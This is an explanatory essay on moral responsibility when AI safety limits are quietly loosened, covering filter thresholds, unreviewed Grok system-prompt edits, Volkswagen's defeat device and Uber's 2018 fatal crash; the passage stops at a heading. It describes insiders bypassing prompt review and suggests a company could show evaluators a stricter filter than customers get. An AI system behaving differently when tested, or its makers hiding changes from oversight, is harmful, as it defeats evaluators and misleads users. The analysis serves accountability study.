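# Whether an AI system's designers are responsible when its ethical limits are quietly changed

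## How an AI system's ethical limits are moved, and what it means to be responsible

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's *ethical limits* are restrictions on what it may do or what people may use it for. The companies that build AI systems set these limits through rules, training, code or release conditions. For example, a general-purpose chatbot will normally refuse to help someone make a nerve agent, and the company that sells it will normally forbid customers to use it for stalking. Companies often revise these limits, and some revisions come with an announcement and a reason. A revision is a *quiet change* if the people it affects get no clear notice of it or no reason for it.

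A *designer*, in the broad sense, is anyone whose choices shape a system's behaviour, including product managers and the people who write its rules as well as engineers and researchers. A designer may have written an ethical limit that a colleague later quietly loosens, or may have loosened it on instruction. Loyalty to an employer can make such a change look like ordinary work, and when a dozen people each had a small part in it, each may feel that someone else was responsible. Whether a given designer is responsible depends partly on how limits are changed in practice and partly on what "responsible" means, since the word has several senses.

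Public administration went through a similar shift earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes how, when government offices automated decisions on benefits and speeding tickets, discretion passed from the officials who met citizens to the managers and computer experts who turned policy into code. The designer of an ethical limit is in much the same position, because one choice settles thousands of cases in advance and the designer will see almost none of them.

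### Where the limits sit

The most visible place to change an AI system's ethical limits is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the system. Lawyers and policy staff usually draft it, and senior managers approve it. Customers have to accept the policy, so the company has to show it to them, and anyone who kept the old version can compare the two, as journalists and campaigners occasionally do.

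Behaviour rules are addressed to the model, not the customer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes such rules in a document called the Model Spec. Companies keep other rules internal, such as the guidelines staff or contractors follow when grading a model's answers. Researchers and policy writers can usually amend both kinds, but outsiders can spot changes only to the published rules.

Rules have little effect until developers train the model to follow them. Developers first give the model example answers to imitate. Human graders or a second model then score its answers, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A research team can therefore move an ethical limit by removing some refusals from the examples or by scoring refusals lower than before. Nobody can detect such a change by inspecting the finished model, which consists of billions of numbers.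 Testers will find it if they ask the old and new versions the same questions and choose the right ones. Users will get different answers but have no way to tell whether the change was deliberate.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that a model receives before each conversation. The developer writes one for its own chatbot, and a business that builds a product on the model usually writes another. Editing a prompt takes minutes and requires no retraining, so one employee can do it alone where controls are lax. Users can see the change if the company publishes the prompt or if they get the model to print it.

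Many systems also have filters, separate programs that score each request or answer for the likelihood of harm and block those that score above a threshold. The threshold is a single number in a configuration file. An engineer on the team that runs the filter can change it, often because a product manager has seen complaints about needless refusals. Raising it reduces the share of requests blocked, but hardly anyone would notice except a colleague who monitors that share.

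Conditions for release are the tests that a model must pass, and the safeguards that a company must have in place, before the model goes on sale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out such conditions in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Executives decide whether to amend release conditions, sometimes with the board's consent. Outsiders can see when a company rewrites a published policy, but they may find no trace of an exception that a few managers grant just before a launch.

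### An invented example: from 0.5 to 0.7

Suppose a company's filter gives every request a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above 0.5. (The company and all the figures are invented.) Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks 500. The company then raises the cut-off to 0.7, and the filter blocks only 200 of those 500 and lets the other 300 through. The model and the usage policy are the same as before, and someone who read every document the company had published would find no sign that the filter now blocks less.

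The company could make the same change in four steps of 0.05, each letting through 75 more requests on average, and each step would look small in a log. To tell whether the limit has moved, engineers need to check which requests get through as well as the cut-off, because a new version of the filter may score requests differently. If it scores everything higher, a cut-off of 0.7 may block just what 0.5 blocked before. If it scores everything lower and nobody changes the cut-off, the filter will block less than it did before.

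A limit may be moved for good reasons, so changing it is not in itself wrong. Suppose 270 of the 300 requests came from nurses with questions about overdoses, novelists and worried parents, and 30 came from people who meant harm. The old cut-off then turned away nine harmless people for every dangerous one. Whether the new cut-off is an improvement depends on what the 30 can do with the answers and on whether another safeguard stops them. Thirty is far too many if the subject is how to culture a pathogen, but probably not if it is how to pick a cheap padlock. A company can also have a reason to keep the change quiet, because announcing the exact cut-off helps people who want to stay just below it. But the people affected then lose the chance to object, and nobody has to write down why the change was worth making.

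### The edits to Grok's prompt

In one real case, a single employee apparently changed Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users of Musk's social network X found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the explanation that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin posted on X. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture made the edit "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. He also wrote that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the edit once users pointed it out.

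Although the edit added a restriction rather than lifting one, it still moved an ethical limit, because Musk had promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and the new line instructed the model to disregard evidence about two named men, one of them the company's owner. An employee wrote the line, but according to The Decoder (2025), the company's review process reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. If that is right, the failure was not the employee's alone.

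On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then posted a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, attributing the behaviour to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) highlighted xAI's statement that somebody had circumvented its code review for prompt changes.

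xAI's statement does not identify that somebody. Its promise to stop "xAI employees" from editing the prompt without review implies an insider, but the talk of a "rogue employee" in VentureBeat's report comes from Grok itself, in a joking reply to a user. A chatbot's account of who edited its prompt is not evidence. So the company attributed the February edit to an individual, left the author of the May edit anonymous, and in both cases the public has only the company's word for what happened.

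In the May statement xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and its page there lists a public collection of them. Publishing prompts helps only if they are the ones in use. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI's retrospective quoted a line from the prompt at fault that told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed a rightward shift in Grok's answers early that month, and that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed it to a change in the system prompt.

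### Senses of "responsible"

Whether the employee who made the February edit was responsible depends on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of the word, and writers on AI have adapted his list. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) starts from causal responsibility, which means only that a person's action is among the causes of an outcome, whether or not the person did anything wrong. The engineer who types 0.7 into the configuration file is causally responsible for the 300 requests that pass, and so are the product manager who asked for the change and whoever built the filter with an adjustable cut-off.

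Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. If the company has put one manager in charge of the filter, it is her job to check changes to the cut-off, whether or not she heard about this one. *What's my role?* (2024) lists ways such arrangements fail: an organisation may assign a duty to nobody, assign it twice, or not communicate it. When a duty is assigned twice, each holder can assume that the other has done the checking.

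Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of moral criticism for something done or left undone. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* follows the philosopher Gary Watson in distinguishing two sides of it: whether an outcome is attributable to someone as its author, and whether other people are entitled to call that person to account. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) develops the second side using the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom accountability holds between an actor and a "forum" that can demand explanations and sometimes impose sanctions. The forum may be a regulator, the press or the people harmed. Quiet changes are troubling partly because a forum cannot demand an explanation for a change it does not know about.

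Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay, to stop or to be punished. It does not always coincide with blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as necessary for liability, whereas *What's my role?* points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The second description fits better with the rule that an employer pays for harm an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

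Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something is done or prevented from now on, whoever was at fault before. For example, a new head of the filter team may have a duty to re-examine the cut-off even though she joined a year after it moved. Forward-looking responsibility overlaps with role responsibility because the latter, in the summary of the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), concerns whose duty it was, "or is", to do something. The declaration adds virtue responsibility, which concerns how trustworthy a person or an organisation is.

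### When blame is fair

Philosophers disagree about much of what responsibility requires, but most accept three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The person must have had some control over the outcome, must have known or been in a position to know what her action could lead to, and must have been free to act otherwise, which at work means having had a reasonable alternative. The core of these conditions is old, and *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces the idea behind Hart's account to Aristotle. On that idea, people are responsible for what they do because they can understand the considerations that bear on it and can direct their own behaviour.

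Each condition invites a familiar defence. Against the first, people in organisations say that if they had not done it, someone else would have. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, grants that this is often true, because employees are often interchangeable. But if every employee can use this defence, nobody is responsible for an act that somebody plainly performed. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if, in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce the outcome, the outcome would not have happened without it. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. An investigator who cannot find who caused the harm that an AI product did to society may still find who raised the cut-off without first looking at a sample of the 300 requests.

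The second defence is ignorance. Thompson holds that it fails if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a particular mistake can still be responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. What counts as negligent changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and was surprised by how fast it spread. Whether he had been careless was debatable at the time, but nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today. Some philosophers go further and argue that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed. A filter's cut-off is unlikely to create such a gap, because a person chose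 the number.

The third defence is "I had no choice", which Thompson advises against taking literally. Officials who say it usually mean that they did not choose the options they had, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. An engineer ordered to raise the cut-off can still ask for a test first or object in writing. She can also refuse, though she might lose her job, and decent people disagree about how much a person must stand to lose before an alternative becomes unreasonable.

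Some of these defences are excuses rather than justifications. A person who offers a justification admits the act but denies that it was wrong. For example, an engineer might say that nine in ten of the blocked requests were harmless and that another safeguard catches the rest. A person who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong, or at least does not defend it, but denies that she deserves full blame. The engineer might say that a colleague assured her the new filter scored everything higher. The sea captain, on reflection, has a justification, since he did the right thing with bad options. Someone can have a justification for moving a limit but none for keeping quiet about it.

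Babuschkin's remarks about the February edit offered an excuse for it, not a defense of the instruction. He said that the employee had meant well and was new, which softens the blame on the employee and also shifts it away from the company. This leaves open who at xAI had set things up so that a new employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner.

### Many hands

That last question leads into the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) gives the standard statement of the problem: many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking what each person caused, and with what knowledge and freedom. He rejected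 assigning responsibility by rank in the hierarchy. He also rejected assigning it to the group as a whole because, as he later put it, this leaves all the members equally to blame or all of them excused, whatever each one did.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, among them Nissenbaum herself, restate the four levels at which she found it in software:

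1. Software comes out of institutions, often companies, in which no one person is responsible for all the decisions.
2. Within the institution several groups write different parts, and they also take in parts that outsiders wrote.
3. The finished system depends on other software systems, which may be unreliable or may fit badly with it.
4. The system runs on hardware, and after an accident it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault.

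All four can operate at once. The textbook case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to early accident reports. The analysts Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

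Machine learning increases the number of people who shape a system. Cooper and colleagues describe a sequence in which one group frames the task and gathers the data, a second picks the type of model, a third trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best, and a fourth monitors it in use. Any of these groups can shift an ethical limit without meaning to. Many developers also start from a model trained by another company, where many people worked on it too. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harms through such a chain as a technical challenge that people can meet.

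Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which several people's actions together produce an outcome and none of them is responsible for it, from fragmented responsibility, in which at least some of them are responsible for different features of it. The invented filter looks like a case of fragmented responsibility. The product manager is responsible for asking, the engineer for not testing, and the filter's owner for not checking. Outsiders can easily mistake this for a void, especially when nobody kept a record.

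Nissenbaum named other barriers to accountability besides many hands, and two of them appear in Grok's case. One is the habit of treating software faults as "bugs" for which no one is responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI attributed the antisemitic posts of July 2025 to "an update to an upstream code path". That is presumably true, but someone wrote the update and someone let it through. The other barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat. Grok's reply in May, in which the chatbot protested that it had only followed its script, is close to an exaggerated version of this.

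In later work, Thompson concedes that the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of individual faults, even after an inquiry has given everyone their due share of blame. He proposes naming particular people to oversee the organisation's procedures, giving them independence and enough inside knowledge, and holding them to account if they fail to repair a defect they could have found. In May 2025, xAI announced additional checks on prompt changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team, which go some way towards this. The company did not say who would be accountable for these measures, and the July update went live less than two months later.

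## Volkswagen's emissions software: loyalty as an excuse

The Volkswagen diesel case did not involve AI, but a court has already decided it. Volkswagen engineers helped design software that broke an emissions limit they had to respect, and the company hid this from regulators and buyers for years. One of the engineers, James Liang, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to prison. He admitted in writing what he knew and when, so we don't have to guess at his state of mind, as we do with whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025. His lawyer also blamed his loyalty to Volkswagen, and the judge responded to that argument.

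The law set Volkswagen's limit, and nobody at the company had the authority to change it. An AI company usually sets its own limits, so a designer who helps to loosen one may have done nothing wrong. Liang's case therefore doesn't help much in deciding when changing a limit is wrong. It is more useful for the narrower question of how far loyalty or an order from above excuses someone who knowingly took part in a wrong.

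### How the software recognised a test

US regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a standard drive cycle, a published schedule of speeds, while instruments measure its exhaust emissions. Since every test follows the same schedule, a program in the car can check whether the current drive matches it.

Volkswagen's software detected whether a car was being tested and then chose between two modes. *Text of the plea agreement entered into by Volkswagen engineer* (2016), a copy of the court document from the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor, describes both. In test mode, the car met the US standard for nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. On the road, the software substantially reduced the emissions controls, and the car sometimes emitted forty times what the standard allowed. Regulators call such software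 a *defeat device*.

An inspector who watched the test saw a car that really was clean while the test lasted. An AI company could do something similar by running a strict filter while outside evaluators test its model and a looser one for customers.

### From a design problem to a cover-up

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 announcement, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for the American market, a project Volkswagen's management considered an important strategic goal. The deception started when they found that they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and also attract enough customers.

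According to the Statement of Facts that Volkswagen accepted as part of its guilty plea, summarised in the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, supervisors asked engineers for software that would turn the emissions controls on for tests and off for the road. The engineers adapted a program from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, despite a warning from engineers that it should "absolutely not be used" in the United States. Some engineers objected in late 2006, but a manager decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. A similar dispute the following year ended the same way, and after that using the software seems to have become routine.

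Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long, which put extra stress on the hardware. In 2014, they changed the software to start each car in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, since a driver has little reason to steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen put the new version into existing cars through an update and told owners that it would improve them. The change was still a quiet one, because Volkswagen notified the owners but gave them a false reason.

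In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests showing far higher emissions than in laboratory tests. California's regulator then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, and staff blamed innocent technical problems. A recall in early 2015 lowered emissions in some cars but left the device in place. Just Auto, citing the indictment, reported that Liang and other team members received a calendar invitation that July warning that regulators were still waiting for answers and that "We still have no good explanations!!!!!"

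One employee finally confirmed the cheating to the authorities, against supervisors' instructions, but the cover-up continued. When a company lawyer warned that an order to preserve documents was coming, engineers were told to "check" theirs. Several took this as a hint to delete them, and thousands were deleted.

In 2006 the engineers had a hard problem, but Volkswagen could have dealt with it honestly by selling a weaker engine, paying for better hardware or staying out of the American diesel market. Loyal employees had more to protect with each year of silence, and by 2015 an honest answer would have exposed years of false certificates and the colleagues behind them.

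### Liang's part and his sentence

Liang had worked for Volkswagen since 1983, at first in its diesel development department in Wolfsburg. He admitted in the plea agreement that he and his colleagues had planned to use the cheating software, although a manager decided to go ahead over the engineers' objections. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, his job was to make the software work by calibrating it to recognise the drive cycles of the American tests. In March 2007 he sat in meetings where colleagues described the emissions technology to federal and Californian regulators without mentioning the software. He moved to the United States in May 2008, became Leader of Diesel Competence, and helped with certification, testing and warranty claims. He also later worked on refining the software and discussed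 with colleagues how to answer the regulators without revealing it.

In September 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. On 25 August 2017 Judge Sean Cox, in Detroit, sentenced him to 40 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and fined him $200,000. Prosecutors had asked for three years and a $20,000 fine, according to The Wall Street Journal's *VW Engineer Is Sentenced* (2017). The defence had asked for as little as 21 months of house arrest. Both sides had accepted in the plea agreement that the sentencing guidelines called for more than the legal maximum of five years.

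Liang's lawyer, Daniel Nixon, told the court that his client was "a good and decent person" who had committed the crime blindly, out of "misguided loyalty to his employer". The Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017) reported the defence more plainly, saying that Liang followed orders to keep his job and support his family. Nixon also denied that Liang was the "mastermind". The prosecutor replied that he was still a pivotal figure, according to CGTN's *VW engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case*. Both descriptions can be true, since a scheme can depend on someone who is not in charge of it.

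Taylor (2017) reports in *Volkswagen Dieselgate engineer jailed* that Judge Cox counted Liang's loyalty against him, calling him a "key enabler" who had been "too loyal" to the company. The judge also doubted that loyalty was Liang's only motive. Volkswagen was paying the rent on a five-bedroom house in an exclusive part of southern California, and the judge thought Liang had not wanted to give up that life, although walking away "would have been the right thing to do".

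The two remarks describe different motives, because a man who stays for the house is not being too loyal. He may have had both, as well-paid employees often do, but the court did not need to separate them. The crime required that he joined the conspiracy knowingly and voluntarily, whatever his reasons.

### What happened to the managers

When the scandal broke, Volkswagen's head in the United States, Michael Horn, blamed "a couple of software engineers". American prosecutors did not accept that, and in January 2017 they announced charges against six executives and managers. Five were believed to be in Germany and unlikely to face an American court. The sixth, Oliver Schmidt, had run the company's environment and engineering office in Michigan. Police arrested him at Miami airport, and he pleaded guilty, partly because of evidence from Liang. In December 2017 Judge Cox sentenced him to seven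 years in prison, just over twice Liang's term.

The first German verdicts on managers of the Volkswagen brand came in May 2025, when the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four of them of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) names the two who received prison terms:

| Defendant | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Jens Hadler, head of diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011 | 4 years 6 months |
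| Hanno Jelden, former head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months |
| A former department head | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| A former board member for development at the Volkswagen brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

The most senior man received the lightest sentence. One likely reason is that the court held each defendant guilty from the time he learned of the software and did not hold them all equally responsible for the damage, according to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The court put the damage at about €2.1 billion. It treated Hadler as the man at the centre of events and gave him a longer sentence than the prosecution had asked for.

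All four had described themselves as scapegoats. The court rejected the claim that they were innocent people taking the blame for others. But the presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed that they were being punished while other guilty people escaped. He said that many people had developed the engines, that the work was divided up within a very hierarchical system, and that some of those with key roles had never been charged. That is a fair complaint about the prosecutors' choices, but it does not lessen what any of the four did. Under Thompson's approach to the problem of many hands, responsibility depends on what each person caused and knew, so the court could convict the four without first finding everyone else.

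These verdicts are not final, because the defendants have appealed. dpa-AFX's *VW-Abgasaffäre ohne Ende* describes a further trial of five people from Volkswagen and a supplier, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to develop the software. The alleged motive is again money, as prosecutors say the five wanted high company profits to increase their own salaries and bonuses. The last of the Braunschweig trials has also opened, with hearings planned until December 2028. According to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, its six defendants are accused of knowing about the device and failing to stop production. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies responsibility, and the court has suspended his case because of his health. A Munich court gave the former head of Audi, Rupert Stadler, a suspended sentence of a year and nine months, and his conviction is final.

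So far, Liang has fared worse than some people far above him, in large part because he lived in California and Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

### Whether a company can be owed loyalty

Nixon's plea assumed that loyalty is good but had gone wrong in this case. The American philosopher Josiah Royce gave the classic defence of that assumption in *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908). He defined loyalty as the willing, practical and thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause, and he thought that a life without it lacked a centre. Royce knew that people can be loyal to terrible causes, and gave pirate crews as an example. He answered with a principle he called "loyalty to loyalty", which holds that a cause is good only so far as it supports loyalty among other people, and bad so far as it destroys it.

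The defeat device fails Royce's test. It worked by exploiting the trust of regulators and buyers, and it put honest carmakers at a disadvantage. A follower of Royce could admire Liang's devotion and still say that the cause did not deserve it. That is roughly what "misguided" means in Nixon's plea, so even Royce, loyalty's best-known defender, gives us grounds to sympathize with Liang but not to excuse him.

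In *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007), Simon Keller doubts that loyalty is a virtue. In his account, to be loyal is to take the side of someone or something partly because of one's own tie to it. Some loyalties are admirable, such as a grown child's to a parent, and others are foolish or vicious. Which kind a loyalty is always depends on something else, such as what the relationship is worth and what the loyal person does for its sake. If Keller is right, "I did it out of loyalty" explains an act but does not by itself count in its favour.

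Keller also argues that loyalty can affect what people believe. In one of his examples, a good friend will go to a friend's poetry reading expecting to like the poems, and will think somewhat better of them than a stranger with the same evidence would. This bias is harmless at a poetry reading but dangerous in an engineer who has to judge whether her employer's product is safe, because she is likely to mistake it for trust that the company has earned.

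Ronald Duska argued more radically, in his 1985 essay *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty*, that companies are not proper objects of loyalty. In his view, loyalty belongs in relationships like family, where people make sacrifices without expecting a reward. A company is an instrument for making profit, and it will normally let an employee go when that is profitable. An employee who treats it like a person gives it a moral standing it does not have. If Duska is right, Liang owed Volkswagen honest work for his salary and had no further duty to it that could compete with his duty to the public.

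Duska's argument goes a little too far. People do form real attachments to a workplace over thirty years, and a workplace includes colleagues as well as finances. In a 1992 reply to Duska, Robert Larmer pointed out that a person can be loyal to someone who isn't loyal in return. He added that being loyal means acting in what one has good reason to think are the other's best interests, and that doing wrong is in nobody's best interests. An employee who refuses to take part in wrongdoing, or even reports it outside the company, can therefore be acting loyally.

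Volkswagen's later history seems to support Larmer's claim that wrongdoing is always bad for the wrongdoer. Volkswagen says the scandal had cost it about €33 billion by 2025, and the engineers who objected in 2006 were trying to spare it that loss. But the argument should not depend on the cost. If nobody had tested the cars on the road, the device might have kept making money, and the engineers would still have been right to object. Larmer's claim is plausible for a person, who has a character to lose, but much less clear for a company.

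The economist Albert Hirschman offers a reply that avoids this difficulty. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he observed that members of a declining organisation can leave or complain, and that loyal members are more inclined to stay and complain. On this view, objecting is the normal way to show loyalty when things go wrong. Hirschman also saw the risk that an organisation learns to hear its dissenters out and then ignore them. Volkswagen's managers heard objections in two successive years and built the device anyway.

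### Colleagues, the company and its mission

"Loyalty to his employer" can cover at least three attachments, and they would have led Liang to different actions. Loyalty to colleagues gives the strongest reason for silence, since telling the truth in 2014 would have exposed people he had worked beside for decades. It is also the kind of loyalty that Duska's argument allows, because colleagues are people and can return it. But colleagues who ask someone to lie for them are taking advantage of the friendship, and loyalty to colleagues would also include loyalty to those who objected.

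Loyalty to the company is a weaker reason for silence and, on Larmer's view, a reason to speak. Loyalty to a mission can support either speaking or silence. Volkswagen sold the cars as "clean diesel", and an engineer who really cared about clean diesel would have hated the defeat device, which abandoned that goal while keeping the label. Employees can therefore use a mission as a standard for judging their employer. But a mission can also keep them from judging it, if they come to believe that the mission depends on the company's success and that almost any compromise is worth it. AI developers often describe their work as a mission, so both possibilities matter for them.

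### What loyalty does to blame

Loyalty would excuse Liang only if it removed one of the usual conditions for blame, which are control, knowledge and a reasonable alternative. It left his control intact. It might have affected his knowledge in the way Keller describes, as Nixon's word "blindly" suggests. However, Liang knew what he was doing, since he admitted in the plea agreement that he understood the Environmental Protection Agency would not certify the cars if it knew about the device.

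Loyalty could be a better excuse for someone less involved in the deception. Suppose an engineer raises the cut-off on a filter because a manager she has trusted for years assures her that another safeguard catches the dangerous requests. If the manager is lying, the engineer's trust explains an honest mistake, and most people would blame her less. But her loyalty reduces her blame only by making the mistake understandable.

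Loyalty is more plausible as a mitigating factor than as an excuse. Someone who cheats for the sake of others seems less selfish than someone who cheats for a bonus, and less likely to cheat again for another employer. But in a well-paid job, a loyal person and a self-interested one would do the same thing, so an outsider can hardly tell the two motives apart. Loyalty is most credible as a motive when the loyal person gives something up for it, and for most of these years Liang's position brought him a salary and a house. Judge Cox attributed the reduction in Liang's sentence to his cooperation with prosecutors, which meant giving evidence against the company and his former colleagues.

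Loyalty also arguably makes the offense worse. A conspiracy depends on secrecy, so a loyal expert is more useful to it than a greedy one, who might sell the secret or leave for a better offer. Loyal employees also most need the message Judge Cox said he wanted to send. AutoRacing1's *Former VW engineer Liang sentenced to 40 months, $200,000 fine* reports that he meant it for other employees in the industry whose employers might ask them to do something illegal.

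This is a good reason for a court not to be much more lenient because of loyalty, but it does not make the loyal person worse than the greedy one. Liang is more to blame because he kept going for about nine years, through repeated certifications and a redesign, and loyalty helps to explain why he did. On balance, his loyalty deserves a small allowance at most, and only for the motive, because the people who breathed the exhaust had no part in his relationship with Volkswagen and he was not entitled to be loyal at their expense.

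### Acting under orders

An order differs from loyalty because it comes from someone else and can carry a threat. The best-known rule on orders comes from the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War. Under its charter, a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could reduce the punishment because of it. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the principle but applied it only if a moral choice was in fact possible for the person who obeyed.

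Lawyers wrote these rules for soldiers and officials, some of whom risked their lives by refusing orders. A Volkswagen engineer who refused would have risked a job, and perhaps a career in a small field. That is a real hardship, especially for someone with a family, but a moral choice was still possible. Employment law supports the same conclusion, because an employee's duty to obey generally covers only lawful instructions. In *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan used Liang's sentence to warn engineers against breaking the law for an employer's benefit.

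An order can still affect a subordinate's blame in two ways. It can pressure her, which may reduce her blame if she would lose a great deal by refusing. It can also give her a reason to believe the act is permissible, because she may assume that someone with more information has checked. Schmidt appealed to something like this when he wrote to Judge Cox that, in a meeting with a regulator, he had followed a script approved by his superiors and a company lawyer. But he knew the script concealed the device, so the lawyer's approval was evidence only that others were willing to hide it too.

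The instruction in 2006 not to get caught is an extreme example, since everyone who heard it could tell that the plan would not survive inspection. A subordinate has less excuse after receiving such an order than before. More uncomfortably, the engineers who objected and were overruled also have less excuse if they then went back to work on the device. Their objection counts in their favour, but it also shows that they understood what was wrong with it.

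A person who gives such an order is responsible for giving it, but that does not reduce the responsibility of the person who carries it out. Hadler's conviction, if it stands, does not make Liang less responsible for his calibration work.

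## Uber's test car: safety settings, a death and who was blamed

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The courts convicted only Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over when the car made a mistake. James Liang knew that his software deceived regulators, but nobody has shown that Uber's engineers planned to deceive anyone, and most of the settings they chose had a sound technical reason.

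The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the events from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers both the software and the decisions of the Advanced Technologies Group, the Uber division that built the software.

### The last six seconds

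The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When the sensors detected an object, the software labelled it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and then relied heavily on that label to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as standing still. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

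Herzberg was walking from the central reservation towards the right-hand side of the road, and the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
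| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, from about 350 feet away. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking steadily across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted that she would cross, because its designers had assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if her label had stayed the same.

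At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then began what Uber called *action suppression*, a one-second pause when the car did not brake, meant to let the software check the hazard and give the operator, Vasquez, a chance to take over. The car covered nearly 19 metres in that second. No alarm sounded until the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez had looked up from the centre console about a second before the crash. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

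### The reasons for the settings

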